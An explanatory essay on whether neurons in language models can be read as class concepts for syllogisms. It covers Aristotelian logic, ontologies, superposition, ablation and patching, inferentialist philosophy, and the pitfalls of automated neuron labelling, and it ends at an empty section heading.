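# Can neurons in language models be read as the concepts a syllogism needs?

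## Syllogisms, ontologies and the parts of a language model

A syllogism is an argument that combines two premises about classes of things into a conclusion about classes. For example:

> All robins are birds.
> All birds are animals.
> Therefore, all robins are animals.

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. If someone removes the last word of the example, a model that handles the task well gives "animals" the highest probability. The network contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, and some may respond mostly to text about birds, others to text about animals. This suggests that the model might have concepts of a bird and an animal, each in neurons that a researcher can identify, and reach its answer by combining them as the argument does.

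The right answer alone is poor evidence for this. "Animals" is the last word of the second premise, so a model that tends to repeat that word would produce the same completion. A model could also have learned from its training text that robins are animals, and answered without using the premises. Telling these explanations apart takes a little logic and some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

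### Terms, forms and validity

The theory of the syllogism goes back to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*. A syllogism's terms are the names of its classes, here "robins", "birds" and "animals". The premises and the conclusion each link a subject term (S) to a predicate term (P), and a quantifier ("all", "some" or "no") fixes how much of the subject class the sentence covers. Logicians label the four kinds of sentence with vowels: A for "all S are P", E for "no S are P", I for "some S are P" and O for "some S are not P". The two premises share a middle term, here "birds", which does not appear in the conclusion.

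A syllogism's mood is the sequence of its three vowels, so the robin argument has the mood AAA. Its figure is the position of the middle term in the two premises. "Birds" is the subject of the premise about animals and the predicate of the premise about robins, which makes this the first figure. Medieval logicians gave AAA-1 the mnemonic name Barbara, for its three a's. Aristotle worked with three figures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* explains, and later logicians added a fourth. Four vowels in three places across four figures give 256 possible forms. Only 24 are valid, and nine of those, though not Barbara, require that none of the classes is empty, which Aristotle in effect assumed.

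An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Barbara is valid because if $A \subseteq B$ (every member of A is a member of B) and $B \subseteq C$, then $A \subseteq C$, whatever the three classes are. Validity therefore doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, give the example "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." The second premise and the conclusion are false, but the argument is as valid as the one about robins.

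Aristotle used examples to show that a pair of premises proves nothing. In "all A are B" and "all C are B", the middle term, B, is the predicate of both premises. If A is robins, B is animals and C is birds, both premises are true and all robins are birds. If C is trout instead, both premises are still true, but no robin is a trout. Since the premises are compatible with both "all A are C" and "no A are C", no conclusion of any of the four kinds follows about A and C. Someone who judges only whether the conclusion sounds right will accept "all robins are birds" and reject "all robins are trout", although the two arguments have the same invalid form. When a conclusion's believability influences a judgement that should depend on form alone, psychologists call it a content effect, or belief bias.

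Textbooks usually put the premise about animals first. The order of the premises does not affect validity, but it may well affect a network that processes text from left to right.

### What an ontology contains

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Knowledge engineers, who build stores of facts from which a program can draw conclusions, use the word for a particular kind of artefact: an explicit set of classes and relations, with rules that fix what follows from them. A very small one might consist of four statements:

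- Robin is a subclass of Bird.
- Bird is a subclass of Animal.
- Bird and Fish are disjoint.
- Pip is a Robin.

Robin, Bird, Animal and Fish are classes, and Pip is an individual. The subclass relation, also called subsumption or "is-a", holds between two classes when every member of the first must belong to the second. Disjoint classes cannot share members. A program called a reasoner derives the consequences of these statements. It derives that Robin is a subclass of Animal, which is Barbara again, and that Pip is an animal. It also derives that no robin is a fish, by a syllogism with one negative premise. If someone adds the statement that Pip is a Fish, the reasoner reports a contradiction.

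The word "must" in the definition of subsumption excludes coincidences. If every bird in a certain garden happens to be a robin, Bird is still not a subclass of Robin, because another kind of bird could fly in. Subsumption also runs one way only, so all birds are animals but not all animals are birds. The names of the classes don't affect the derivations. If an engineer renamed Bird to X17 throughout, the reasoner would derive the same things about X17. With neurons, by contrast, a researcher tends to start with a label, such as "birds", and has yet to find the relations that would make it useful for inference.

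Writers on AI alignment often use "ontology" far more loosely than engineers do, to mean the concepts a model thinks in or, more cautiously, whatever distinctions its internal activity makes. In the second sense, almost every system has an ontology. A thermostat has one with two categories, too cold and warm enough. The engineer's sense requires more, so a claim that a language model contains that kind of ontology could be false.

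### From tokens to neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two contributions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

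$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it.

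Attention heads take in the vectors of earlier positions, while an MLP block works only on the vector at its own position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). In the robin example, "birds" appears at two positions, and the model has to produce its answer at a third, the final "are". Attention heads must carry whatever the answer requires to that position before any neuron there can act on it.

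An MLP block expands the residual vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes them through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length. A neuron's activation is one number in the longer list, measured after the nonlinear function. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses this definition and adds that the block multiplies the activation by one fixed row of its output matrix to produce the neuron's whole contribution. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025).

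In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation is $f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$. Here $x$ is the residual vector after a rescaling step, $w_{\text{in}}$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $w_{\text{in}}$, so one can think of the neuron as a detector for that direction. More recent models, the Llama family among them, have gated neurons with two detectors each. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation, leaving out constants, as

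$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

and the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream as

$$a\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

The Swish function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative. Only the number $a$ changes with the input, since the three weight vectors are fixed.

Suppose the gate's dot product is 3 and the other is 2. Then $a$ is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If the second dot product is −2, $a$ is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, which makes sense for the older design. But in a gated model, a strongly negative activation has just as much effect, and the neuron may have a different meaning for each sign. Arora and colleagues therefore attach a plus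 or minus to the neurons they name.

What a neuron responds to can also differ from what it does. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 models and found that many neurons in the early-middle layers add more of the direction they detect, whereas neurons in the later layers tended to remove it. So a late neuron that responds strongly to birds might remove the bird direction from the residual stream, and a label based on its responses would not show this.

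### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that respond to only one recognisable thing seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things people regard as unrelated. One such neuron might be active on text about birds and also on the wording of legal contracts. This makes a model's class concepts harder to find than they would be if every neuron responded to one thing.

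A common explanation is superposition. It assumes that a network represents properties of its input as directions in the space of its activations. Interpretability researchers call such a direction, or a learned unit that represents a property in the same way, a feature. In superposition, the network represents more features than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks learned only the two most important features, each in its own dimension, when all five were usually present, but they learned all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

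This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along its neighbour's direction is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ even though the neighbour is absent. A nonlinear function with a suitable threshold can filter out small false readings like this one. It works less well when several features are present at once, because their false readings add up. The arrangement is therefore useful only for features that seldom occur together.

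A neuron is one axis of the space of activations in the MLP block. The nonlinear function acts on each axis separately, which gives features some tendency to line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate in it to have a meaning of its own. Even in the MLP block, features cannot all line up with the axes when they outnumber them, a condition called superposition. Some neurons are then polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when features at right angles to one another are rotated away from the axes.

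Researchers who want cleaner units often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of many. Given an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes a longer vector

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, the two $b$'s are learned offsets and $g$ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries at zero. From the few remaining entries it reconstructs $x$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries, in the hope that each entry will come to stand for one thing. The entry for birds would then stay at zero on legal contracts.

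That hope has had mixed success. The reconstruction is never exact, and an SAE may split one feature into several. A more serious problem, which Shi and colleagues cite from Korznikov and co-workers, is that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Meanwhile, the case against plain neurons has weakened. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb form to match a singular or plural subject. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, a circuit roughly as small as the best ones built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's compressed output instead of the neurons, which made circuits about 100 times larger when the method was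 otherwise identical. Grammatical number is a much simpler property than membership in the class of birds, so neurons may still carry class concepts, but this result doesn't show that they do.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers intervene on a unit to find out whether it matters to an answer. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero or with its average and measure how the output changes. Suppose the logit of "animals" exceeds the logit of "birds" by 3 at the end of the robin example, which makes "animals" about 20 times as probable. A researcher sets one neuron to zero and runs the model again. The difference falls to 1, a ratio of about 2.7, so the neuron contributed to the preference for "animals". (The numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues use this same measure, the logit of the correct term minus the logit of the middle term.) If the neuron is rarely zero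 in ordinary text, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Many researchers therefore prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average over a set of texts.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Arora and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". One could run the model on "The parent" and replace a single neuron's activation with its value from "The parents". If the logit of "are" rises relative to that of "is", the neuron carries information about number. The two prompts should differ as little as possible, since any difference between them can affect the result. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applies the method to several languages, and its example prompts differ only in the subject pronoun and the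 verb ending it requires.

The middle term is the natural part of a syllogism to change. Kim and colleagues take "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and replace the second B with a letter that appears nowhere else, so that the premises no longer connect. They then restore activations from the intact version, one component at a time, to see which ones bring back the preference for C. They begin with letters because a model could complete a syllogism made of words from general knowledge. If the second premise of a syllogism about robins were changed to "All fish are animals", the model could still answer "animals", and the change would hardly affect its output.

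Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from the company Lexsi Labs, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Later in the models, the researchers tested 81 units and directions, chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the verdict. When the researchers weakened the signal in the main neurons, the counterweights opposed the verdict less and eventually supported it. Removing a main neuron therefore affects the final answer by less than the neuron's own contribution. So a "bird" neuron may still matter even if ablating it has little effect.

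### The four parts of the claim

Someone who says that neurons in a language model are class concepts, and that the model infers with them, makes four claims at once:

1. Some unit in the model represents a class, such as birds.
2. The model represents subsumption, for instance that every bird is an animal.
3. When the model completes a syllogism, it uses these representations, and uses them as the form of the argument requires.
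4. The labelled units together make an ontology that someone could use.

A model could represent classes without representing subsumption. For example, it might have one neuron for birds and another for animals, with nothing connecting them. Both neurons being active on the word "robin" would not be enough, because joint activity is symmetric and so does not distinguish "all birds are animals" from "all animals are birds". It also does not distinguish subsumption from words appearing together. A neuron for nests might be active on the same text, although no bird is a nest. To represent subsumption, the model needs something that makes both distinctions.

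A model could encode subsumption without using it in the inference. It might encode that birds are animals, use this when it answers questions about zoology, and still complete the robin syllogism by repeating the last word of the second premise. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well. Arora and colleagues found a possible case when they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They sorted 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions into six groups, among them "Texas", "capital" and "state", and rescaled the activations of each group in turn. Rescaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Rescaling the "state" group did not, although its label names the kind of class one would expect the model to need. Other neurons may have compensated, so the test does not prove that the model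 made no use of the group, but one could not have predicted the result from the label.

Inference according to form could also succeed without a usable ontology. In "All A are B. All B are C", the letters name no class that the model could have learned beforehand. A mechanism that handles such arguments must use connections from the prompt, and these need not persist after the text ends. Even with ordinary words, a model might have just enough units to get from robins to animals but no unit for fish, or it might have two units for birds, only one of which responds to penguins. It would complete the robin syllogism correctly and for the right reason, but an engineer who exported its labelled units to a reasoner could not use them to derive that no robin is a fish.

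## Which concepts a syllogism needs

A reasoner can complete "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are..." without knowing what the letters stand for. The robin syllogism has the same form, which suggests that a language model doesn't need a concept of a bird to complete it, even if it has one. But some closely related arguments do require some knowledge of birds.

### The argument from formal validity

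The argument that the robin syllogism requires no concept of a bird has four premises:

1. Barbara is valid whatever classes its three terms name.
2. If a form is valid whatever its terms name, a procedure can draw the right conclusion without any information about the classes.
3. For Barbara, that procedure has to read the quantifiers, recognise that the middle term recurs in the right places, and apply a rule that links the outer terms.
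4. None of these three abilities includes a concept of a bird.

Therefore, a reasoner that has both premises of the robin syllogism needs no concept of a bird to conclude that all robins are animals.

The first premise follows from the transitivity of inclusion. The second and third are easiest to check by writing the procedure down. Given "All wugs are blickets. All blickets are toves", the procedure checks that both sentences begin with "all". It then finds the word that is the predicate of one sentence and the subject of the other, "blickets", drops it, and joins what remains into "All wugs are toves". A few lines of code could do this, and they would work equally well on sentences about robins.

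Each ability matters. If the second sentence began with "some blickets", nothing would follow about wugs. If it were "All toves are blickets", the middle term would still appear in both sentences, but in the wrong place, as in the argument about trout.

The reasoner also has to apply the rule. Suppose it only stored, as a third premise, "If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C." It would need another rule to get from the three premises to the conclusion, and storing that rule as a fourth premise would lead to the same problem. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. So a language model that follows Barbara may have no neuron that stands for the rule. The rule may exist only in how the weights carry information from the premises to the answer.

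The fourth premise is the weakest, because recognising a recurring term sometimes requires knowing what it means. In "All robins are birds. All avians are animals", no noun recurs, so the procedure fails, although someone who knows that avians are birds can draw the conclusion. The opposite problem arises in "All the places where these herons nest are banks. All banks are businesses", where "banks" recurs but names two different classes. The argument therefore holds only where the same word keeps the same meaning, as "birds" does in the robin syllogism.

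A model might use class concepts even if a reasoner could do without them. For example, Kim and colleagues found a circuit that completes syllogisms whose terms are letters, but a model with such a circuit might still use class concepts when the terms are familiar.

### Stated and unstated premises

The premise of "Robins are birds, so robins are animals" does not connect birds to animals. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and they traditionally treat this one as the syllogism Barbara with "all birds are animals" left out. The reasoner has to supply that premise from memory.

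One can find out which knowledge an argument depends on by putting nonsense words in place of familiar ones:

| Premises given | What follows about the first class | Knowledge of classes required |
|---|---|---|
| All wugs are blickets. All blickets are toves. | All wugs are toves. | None |
| All robins are birds. All birds are plants. | All robins are plants. | None, and knowledge of birds favours the wrong answer |
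| All wugs are blickets. | Nothing new | None would help |
| All wugs are birds. | All wugs are animals. | All birds are animals |
| All robins are birds. | All robins are animals. | All birds are animals, or all robins are animals |

"All wugs are birds" is a better test than "All robins are birds", because a model can't have already learned that wugs are animals. If it completes "All wugs are birds, so all wugs are..." with "animals", it probably derived that from "birds". A choice between "animals" and "plants" would be more informative than an open completion, because "vertebrates" would also be a correct completion.

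The same stored knowledge can help with one argument and interfere with another. A link from birds to animals supplies the premise missing from the argument about wugs. When the prompt states that all birds are plants, the same link favours "animals" over the valid conclusion, which is a content effect. So if ablating such a link changes the model's answers, the interpretation depends on whether the prompt stated both premises.

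A model might complete even the enthymeme about wugs using only an association between the words "birds" and "animals", learned from sentences that contain both. Whether it would then have a concept of a bird depends on what a concept is.

### Inference from content

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars denied that an argument like this needs another premise. He thought "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" could be a good inference as it stands, because of the content of "raining" and "wet". Sellars and Robert Brandom, who developed his ideas, call this material inference. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), which explains recent work by Brandom and Ulf Hlobil, gives another example: inferring "New York is to the east of California" from "California is to the west of New York". If we replaced "east" and "west" with arbitrary letters, the inference would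 no longer be good.

A traditional logician can reply that each example has a hidden premise, such as "If one place is west of another, the second is east of the first." That works for compass directions but less well for another of the Topos Institute's examples, the inference from "It's a cat" to "It has four legs". The hidden premise can't be "All cats have four legs", because some cats have lost one. "All cats that have not lost a leg have four legs" is also false, because some cats are born with three. Each corrected premise has further exceptions, and nobody who infers that a cat has four legs has the whole list in mind.

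This argument against hidden premises isn't decisive. Corfield, in *Brandom and material inference*, asks whether hidden premises seem so numerous only because of the logic that Sellars and Brandom had in mind. Ten colours would require 90 separate premises such as "If something is red all over, it is not green all over", but the single premise that nothing has two colours all over would replace them. A defender of hidden premises could also handle the cat example with the premise "Nearly all cats have four legs". This makes the conclusion probable, and learning that the cat lost a leg makes it improbable. But an argument with that premise isn't a valid syllogism, so the defender has conceded that much good reasoning isn't formally valid.

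Brandom also uses inference to explain what it is to have a concept, a position called inferentialism. A thermostat responds to cold, and a parrot could learn to squawk a word when the temperature drops. According to Brandom, neither has the concept of cold, because the response plays no part in making claims and giving reasons for them. Brandom (2018) holds that understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it, and what is incompatible with it. Someone who understands "Pip is a bird" knows that it commits them to "Pip is an animal", that "Pip is a robin" would entitle them to it, and that it rules out "Pip is a fish". The small ontology in the previous section makes these connections explicit.

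On this view, people treat "Pip is a bird" as a reason for "Pip is an animal" before they can say "All birds are animals". Words such as "if" and "all" then let them state, question or reject that inference. The Topos Institute calls this logical expressivism. It is compatible with the validity of Barbara, the form "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". An inferentialist can accept that a reasoner completes this syllogism by form alone, and add that a reasoner that can do only this has no concept of a bird.

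### What would count as evidence in a network

Someone who accepts the argument from formal validity would expect the same components to produce the answer whether the terms are robins, wugs or letters. A neuron for birds would matter only as a tag marking a repeated term. If a researcher replaced that tag with another in both premises, the model should still connect the outer terms. When the model has to conclude from "All wugs are birds" that all wugs are animals, they would look for a stored link from birds to animals and expect the model to fail without it.

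An inferentialist would ask what activates the neuron and what its activity leads to. "Robin" should activate it, and its activity should make "animal" more likely and "fish" less likely. Further information should sometimes cancel a consequence, so that the model stops predicting that a bird will fly when the text describes it as a penguin. No neuron could meet these conditions on its own, since they concern its connections to the rest of the network. They also leave out the part of Brandom's account in which a speaker who makes a claim takes responsibility for it. Tracing causes from one neuron to another can't settle whether a language model does this.

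Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a less demanding standard, treating a feature as something like a concept when it unites different manifestations of one thing. Their example is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. They don't think this is enough, because the feature might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. They say it should also activate most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing it should change the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature, the model brought unrelated conversations back to the bridge.

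Beckmann and Queloz treat factual connections between features as a separate category, which they call state-of-the-world understanding. On their account, a model could have a concept of a bird without yet connecting it to animals. Brandom would deny that this was a concept. The disagreement is partly about the word "concept", but it also affects what we can conclude from a result. Evidence that a feature responds to birds and nothing else, and that it influences the output, would meet Beckmann and Queloz's standard but would not show whether the model can infer anything about animals.

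### When concepts are sets of inputs

There is a quick way to get from neurons to syllogisms. Suppose each neuron stands for the set of inputs that activate it above some threshold $t$:

$$E(N) = \{x : a_N(x) > t\}$$

where $a_N(x)$ is the activation of neuron $N$ on input $x$. If every input that activates the robin neuron activates the bird neuron, and every input that activates the bird neuron activates the animal neuron, then

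$$E(\text{robin}) \subseteq E(\text{bird}) \subseteq E(\text{animal}),$$

and so $E(\text{robin}) \subseteq E(\text{animal})$. The neurons seem to satisfy Barbara automatically.

Three neurons can fit the form of a syllogism, but so can any three devices that respond to nested sets of conditions. Three thermometers with alarms that go off above 30, 20 and 10 degrees are an example. Every temperature that sets off the 30-degree alarm sets off the 20-degree alarm, and every temperature that sets off the 20-degree alarm sets off the 10-degree alarm, so every temperature that sets off the 30-degree alarm sets off the 10-degree alarm. The person who compares the three sets of temperatures draws this conclusion. The alarms are not connected, and none of them infers anything.

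The same is true of the neurons. When a model processes a text, it computes each neuron's activation at each token. It doesn't compute the set of all texts that would activate a neuron, or compare such sets. The inclusion could play a part in the model's reasoning only if activity in the bird neuron helped cause activity in the animal neuron, or in something else that leads to the answer. The bird neuron can't directly affect the animal neuron if both are in the same MLP block, because the block computes them in parallel. Even if the animal neuron is in a later layer, both neurons might respond to the word "robin" independently, as the alarms respond to the temperature.

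Researchers who build knowledge bases have long made a similar distinction. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, quotes Brian Cantwell Smith's hypothesis that a system that reasons with represented knowledge must have parts that outside observers naturally take to express what it knows. Those parts must also help cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge, whatever observers think they mean. Nested sets of inputs can satisfy the first condition, but they provide no evidence about the second.

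On the set reading, a neuron that never activates would also represent a subclass of every class, because its set is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. Another problem is that the sets contain texts, which don't stand in the same relations as the things they describe. For example, "A robin is not a fish" might activate both a robin neuron and a fish neuron, although no robin is a fish. In real models, one such set usually includes another only approximately, which makes chains of inclusions less reliable.

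### Penguins, Tweety and the meanings of "is a"

Set inclusion allows no exceptions, but many ordinary sentences about kinds do. People accept "birds fly" although they know that penguins don't. Linguists call such sentences generics. Consider this argument:

> Penguins are birds.
> Birds fly.
> Therefore, penguins fly.

The argument is valid if "birds fly" means that all birds fly, but then that premise is false. If the sentence is a generic, it is true, but the argument is invalid. "Birds are animals" has the same grammar as "birds fly" but no exceptions, so a reasoner needs to know something about birds, as well as grammar, to tell which sentences it can use in Barbara. The argument from formal validity avoids this difficulty only because its premises contain an explicit "all".

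Brachman and Levesque (2005) treat "birds fly" as a default, a rule that a program applies unless it has information to the contrary. Ordinary entailment is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion, but a program that uses defaults can withdraw "Pip flies" when given the information that Pip is a penguin. Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, grants that a system in which any property can have exceptions seems to handle three-legged elephants easily. But such a system cannot represent descriptions whose meaning depends on their parts. If every property of elephants can be cancelled, for example, the system has no guarantee that a three-legged elephant is an elephant.

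Recording a generic as a subsumption can lead to a false conclusion in a real knowledge base. *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (Burgun and Bodenreider, 2001) reports a case in the Metathesaurus, a collection of about 800,000 medical concepts at the US National Library of Medicine. The Metathesaurus listed Addison's disease as an autoimmune disease, which is true of many cases but not all, because tuberculosis can also cause it. By transitivity, tuberculous Addison's disease would then be an autoimmune disease, which is false.

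The word "is" causes a different problem in "Tweety is a bird. Birds are a class. Therefore, Tweety is a class." Both premises are true, but the conclusion is absurd. Tweety is a member of the class of birds, and that class is a member of the class of classes, but membership isn't transitive, as subsumption is. *Basic taxonomic structures and levels of abstraction* (Fernandez and Eastman, 1990) classifies Tweety as a canary and treats birds as a generalisation of canaries, sparrows and eagles. Since every canary is a bird, Tweety is a bird. Weida notes that many systems therefore use "instance-of" for the link from an individual to a class and keep "is-a" for the link between classes.

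If we treat a neuron as a set of inputs, we lose the distinction between an individual and a subclass. The bird neuron's set contains both a text about Tweety and a text about canaries in general, and nothing in the set shows which is which. If a model represents the difference, it must do so elsewhere.

"Is-a" is ambiguous even when it links two classes. Brachman (1983) catalogued its common interpretations in *What IS-A Is and Isn't*, a paper on semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled nodes and links. The list in Burgun and Bodenreider includes the relation of a subset to a larger set and conceptual containment, in which one concept is part of the definition of another, as "polygon" is part of the definition of "triangle". A link can also restrict what fills a role, as when a system requires a person's age to be a number, or connect a set to its prototype, so that "the robin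 has a red breast" describes a typical robin and allows for young ones without red breasts. Only some of these meanings support Barbara. Brachman recommended breaking is-a into its separate meanings and building knowledge bases from those.

A single label can likewise cover both a class and its typical member. Burgun and Bodenreider found that "hip dislocation" in the Metathesaurus stood for both dislocations in general and the usual kind, which results from an injury. Congenital hip dislocation came under the same heading, so the hierarchy implied that a condition present from birth was an injury. The label "birds" on a neuron could have the same ambiguity. If the neuron responds strongly to robins and sparrows but barely to penguins, it may represent the typical bird. A link from it to flying would then be reasonable as a default, but a model that treated the link as subsumption would infer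 that penguins fly.

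## When a neuron counts as representing a class

The neurons of a language model have numbers but no labels. A second language model usually supplies a label, such as "birds", after reading some of the text on which the neuron was active. Treating the neuron as a class concept means relying on that label, so it matters how researchers produce and check labels.

### How a neuron gets its label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

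1. Run the model on a large amount of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and collect the passages with the highest activations.
2. Show these passages to a second model, with the activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and have it write a short description, such as "mentions of birds".
3. Give only the description to a simulator, a model that reads other passages and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

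A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron's activations. Suppose the real activations on the five words "The robin ate the worm" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 1. From the description "mentions of birds", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.99. If the test also includes "The tenant shall pay rent", where the real activations are 0, 7, 0, 0 and 5 and the simulator predicts only zeros, the correlation over all ten words falls to 0.64. So a high score is weak evidence for a description unless the test passages include the kinds of text on which it could fail.

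Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most of the descriptions scored very low, and Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, reached 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent of the total, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variance in activation (a correlation of about 0.71 or more).

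A neuron with a single meaning can still get a low score. GPT-4 may have missed the meaning or described it too broadly, or the simulator may have applied a good description badly. Feldhus and Kopf also warn of the opposite error, in which a high score reflects the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

Researchers have since changed every step. Some methods sample many candidate descriptions and keep the best. Paulo and colleagues (2024) replaced the predicted numbers with a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text activates the unit. Others test a description causally by changing the unit's activation and checking whether the output changes as the description implies. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron to have several descriptions. It breaks the text that activates a neuron into small pieces of meaning, groups similar pieces, describes each group,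 and revises the descriptions by comparing them with the neuron's activations. For one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the pieces fell into several well-separated groups, which a single label would have hidden.

Labels can also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of neurons and SAE features, shows two descriptions of the same SAE feature from Qwen3-32B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "the impact, the most, the risks", which sounds like a theme from a business report. GPT-5 mini described a detector of common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be".

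### Why the strongest examples mislead

A neuron might be active on 80 of the 100 mentions of birds in a collection of text, and on 320 other tokens. Its recall, the proportion of bird mentions that activate it, is 0.8. Its precision, the proportion of its activations that fall on bird mentions, is 80 out of 400, or 0.2. Yet its 20 strongest activations might all be on birds, so a researcher who looked only at those would have no reason to doubt the label "birds".

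A higher threshold would improve the precision. If the 40 strongest activations are all on birds, a researcher who counts only those gets a precision of 1, though the recall drops to 0.4. But later layers also receive the activations below the researcher's threshold. Suppose the neuron's average activation is 5 on the 80 bird mentions and 1 on the 320 other tokens. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so 44 per cent of its total contribution (320 of 720) falls on text that isn't about birds.

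Both precision and recall matter for a syllogism. If a neuron stands for "bird", the middle term of the robin argument, then "all robins are birds" requires it to be active on every mention of a robin, which is doubtful when recall is low. "All birds are animals" requires it to be active only on animals, which is doubtful when precision is low. For example, a neuron that is active on birds and legal contracts can satisfy the first premise but not the second. If a neuron is active on robins and sparrows but not on penguins, it satisfies "all birds are animals" but fails for an argument that begins "all penguins are birds".

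Researchers knew about this problem before language models began writing the labels. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an older language model from Google. The passages that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a simple theme in one collection of text but suggested a different theme in another. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by checking whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that referred to the described concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

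Recent work has found similar failures. In *DUNE* (2026), a neuron automatically labeled "mathematical limits and infinity" was active on a formula for a logarithm, but also on a passage about chicken and waffles and another about the federal no-fly list. The researchers split such neurons into subunits, each active in only some of the situations that activate the whole neuron. The subunits they list have narrower descriptions, such as sports statistics, physical measurements and copyright notices.

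A neuron whose label suggests a class can also turn out to respond to a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked in GPT-2 for neurons that detect a particular word form and checked whether they distinguish its senses. Of these neurons, 67.3 per cent did not, and only 0.1 per cent clearly responded to one sense. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify a word's sense from the activations of groups of neurons. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent with sense-selective neurons, 68.9 per cent with random neurons, and 41.9 per cent, close to chance, with neurons that did not distinguish senses. So the model represented the senses, but mostly not in the neurons that a search for the word would find first.

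A neuron that responds to "banks" in every sense of the word could help a model notice that a term recurs in two premises, but it would also make the herons' banks and the businesses look like one middle term. To show that a neuron represents birds, a researcher would need to find it active on "robin" and "sparrow", which do not contain the word "bird", and on "crane" only when it means the bird, not the machine.

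### Detection, separation and approximation

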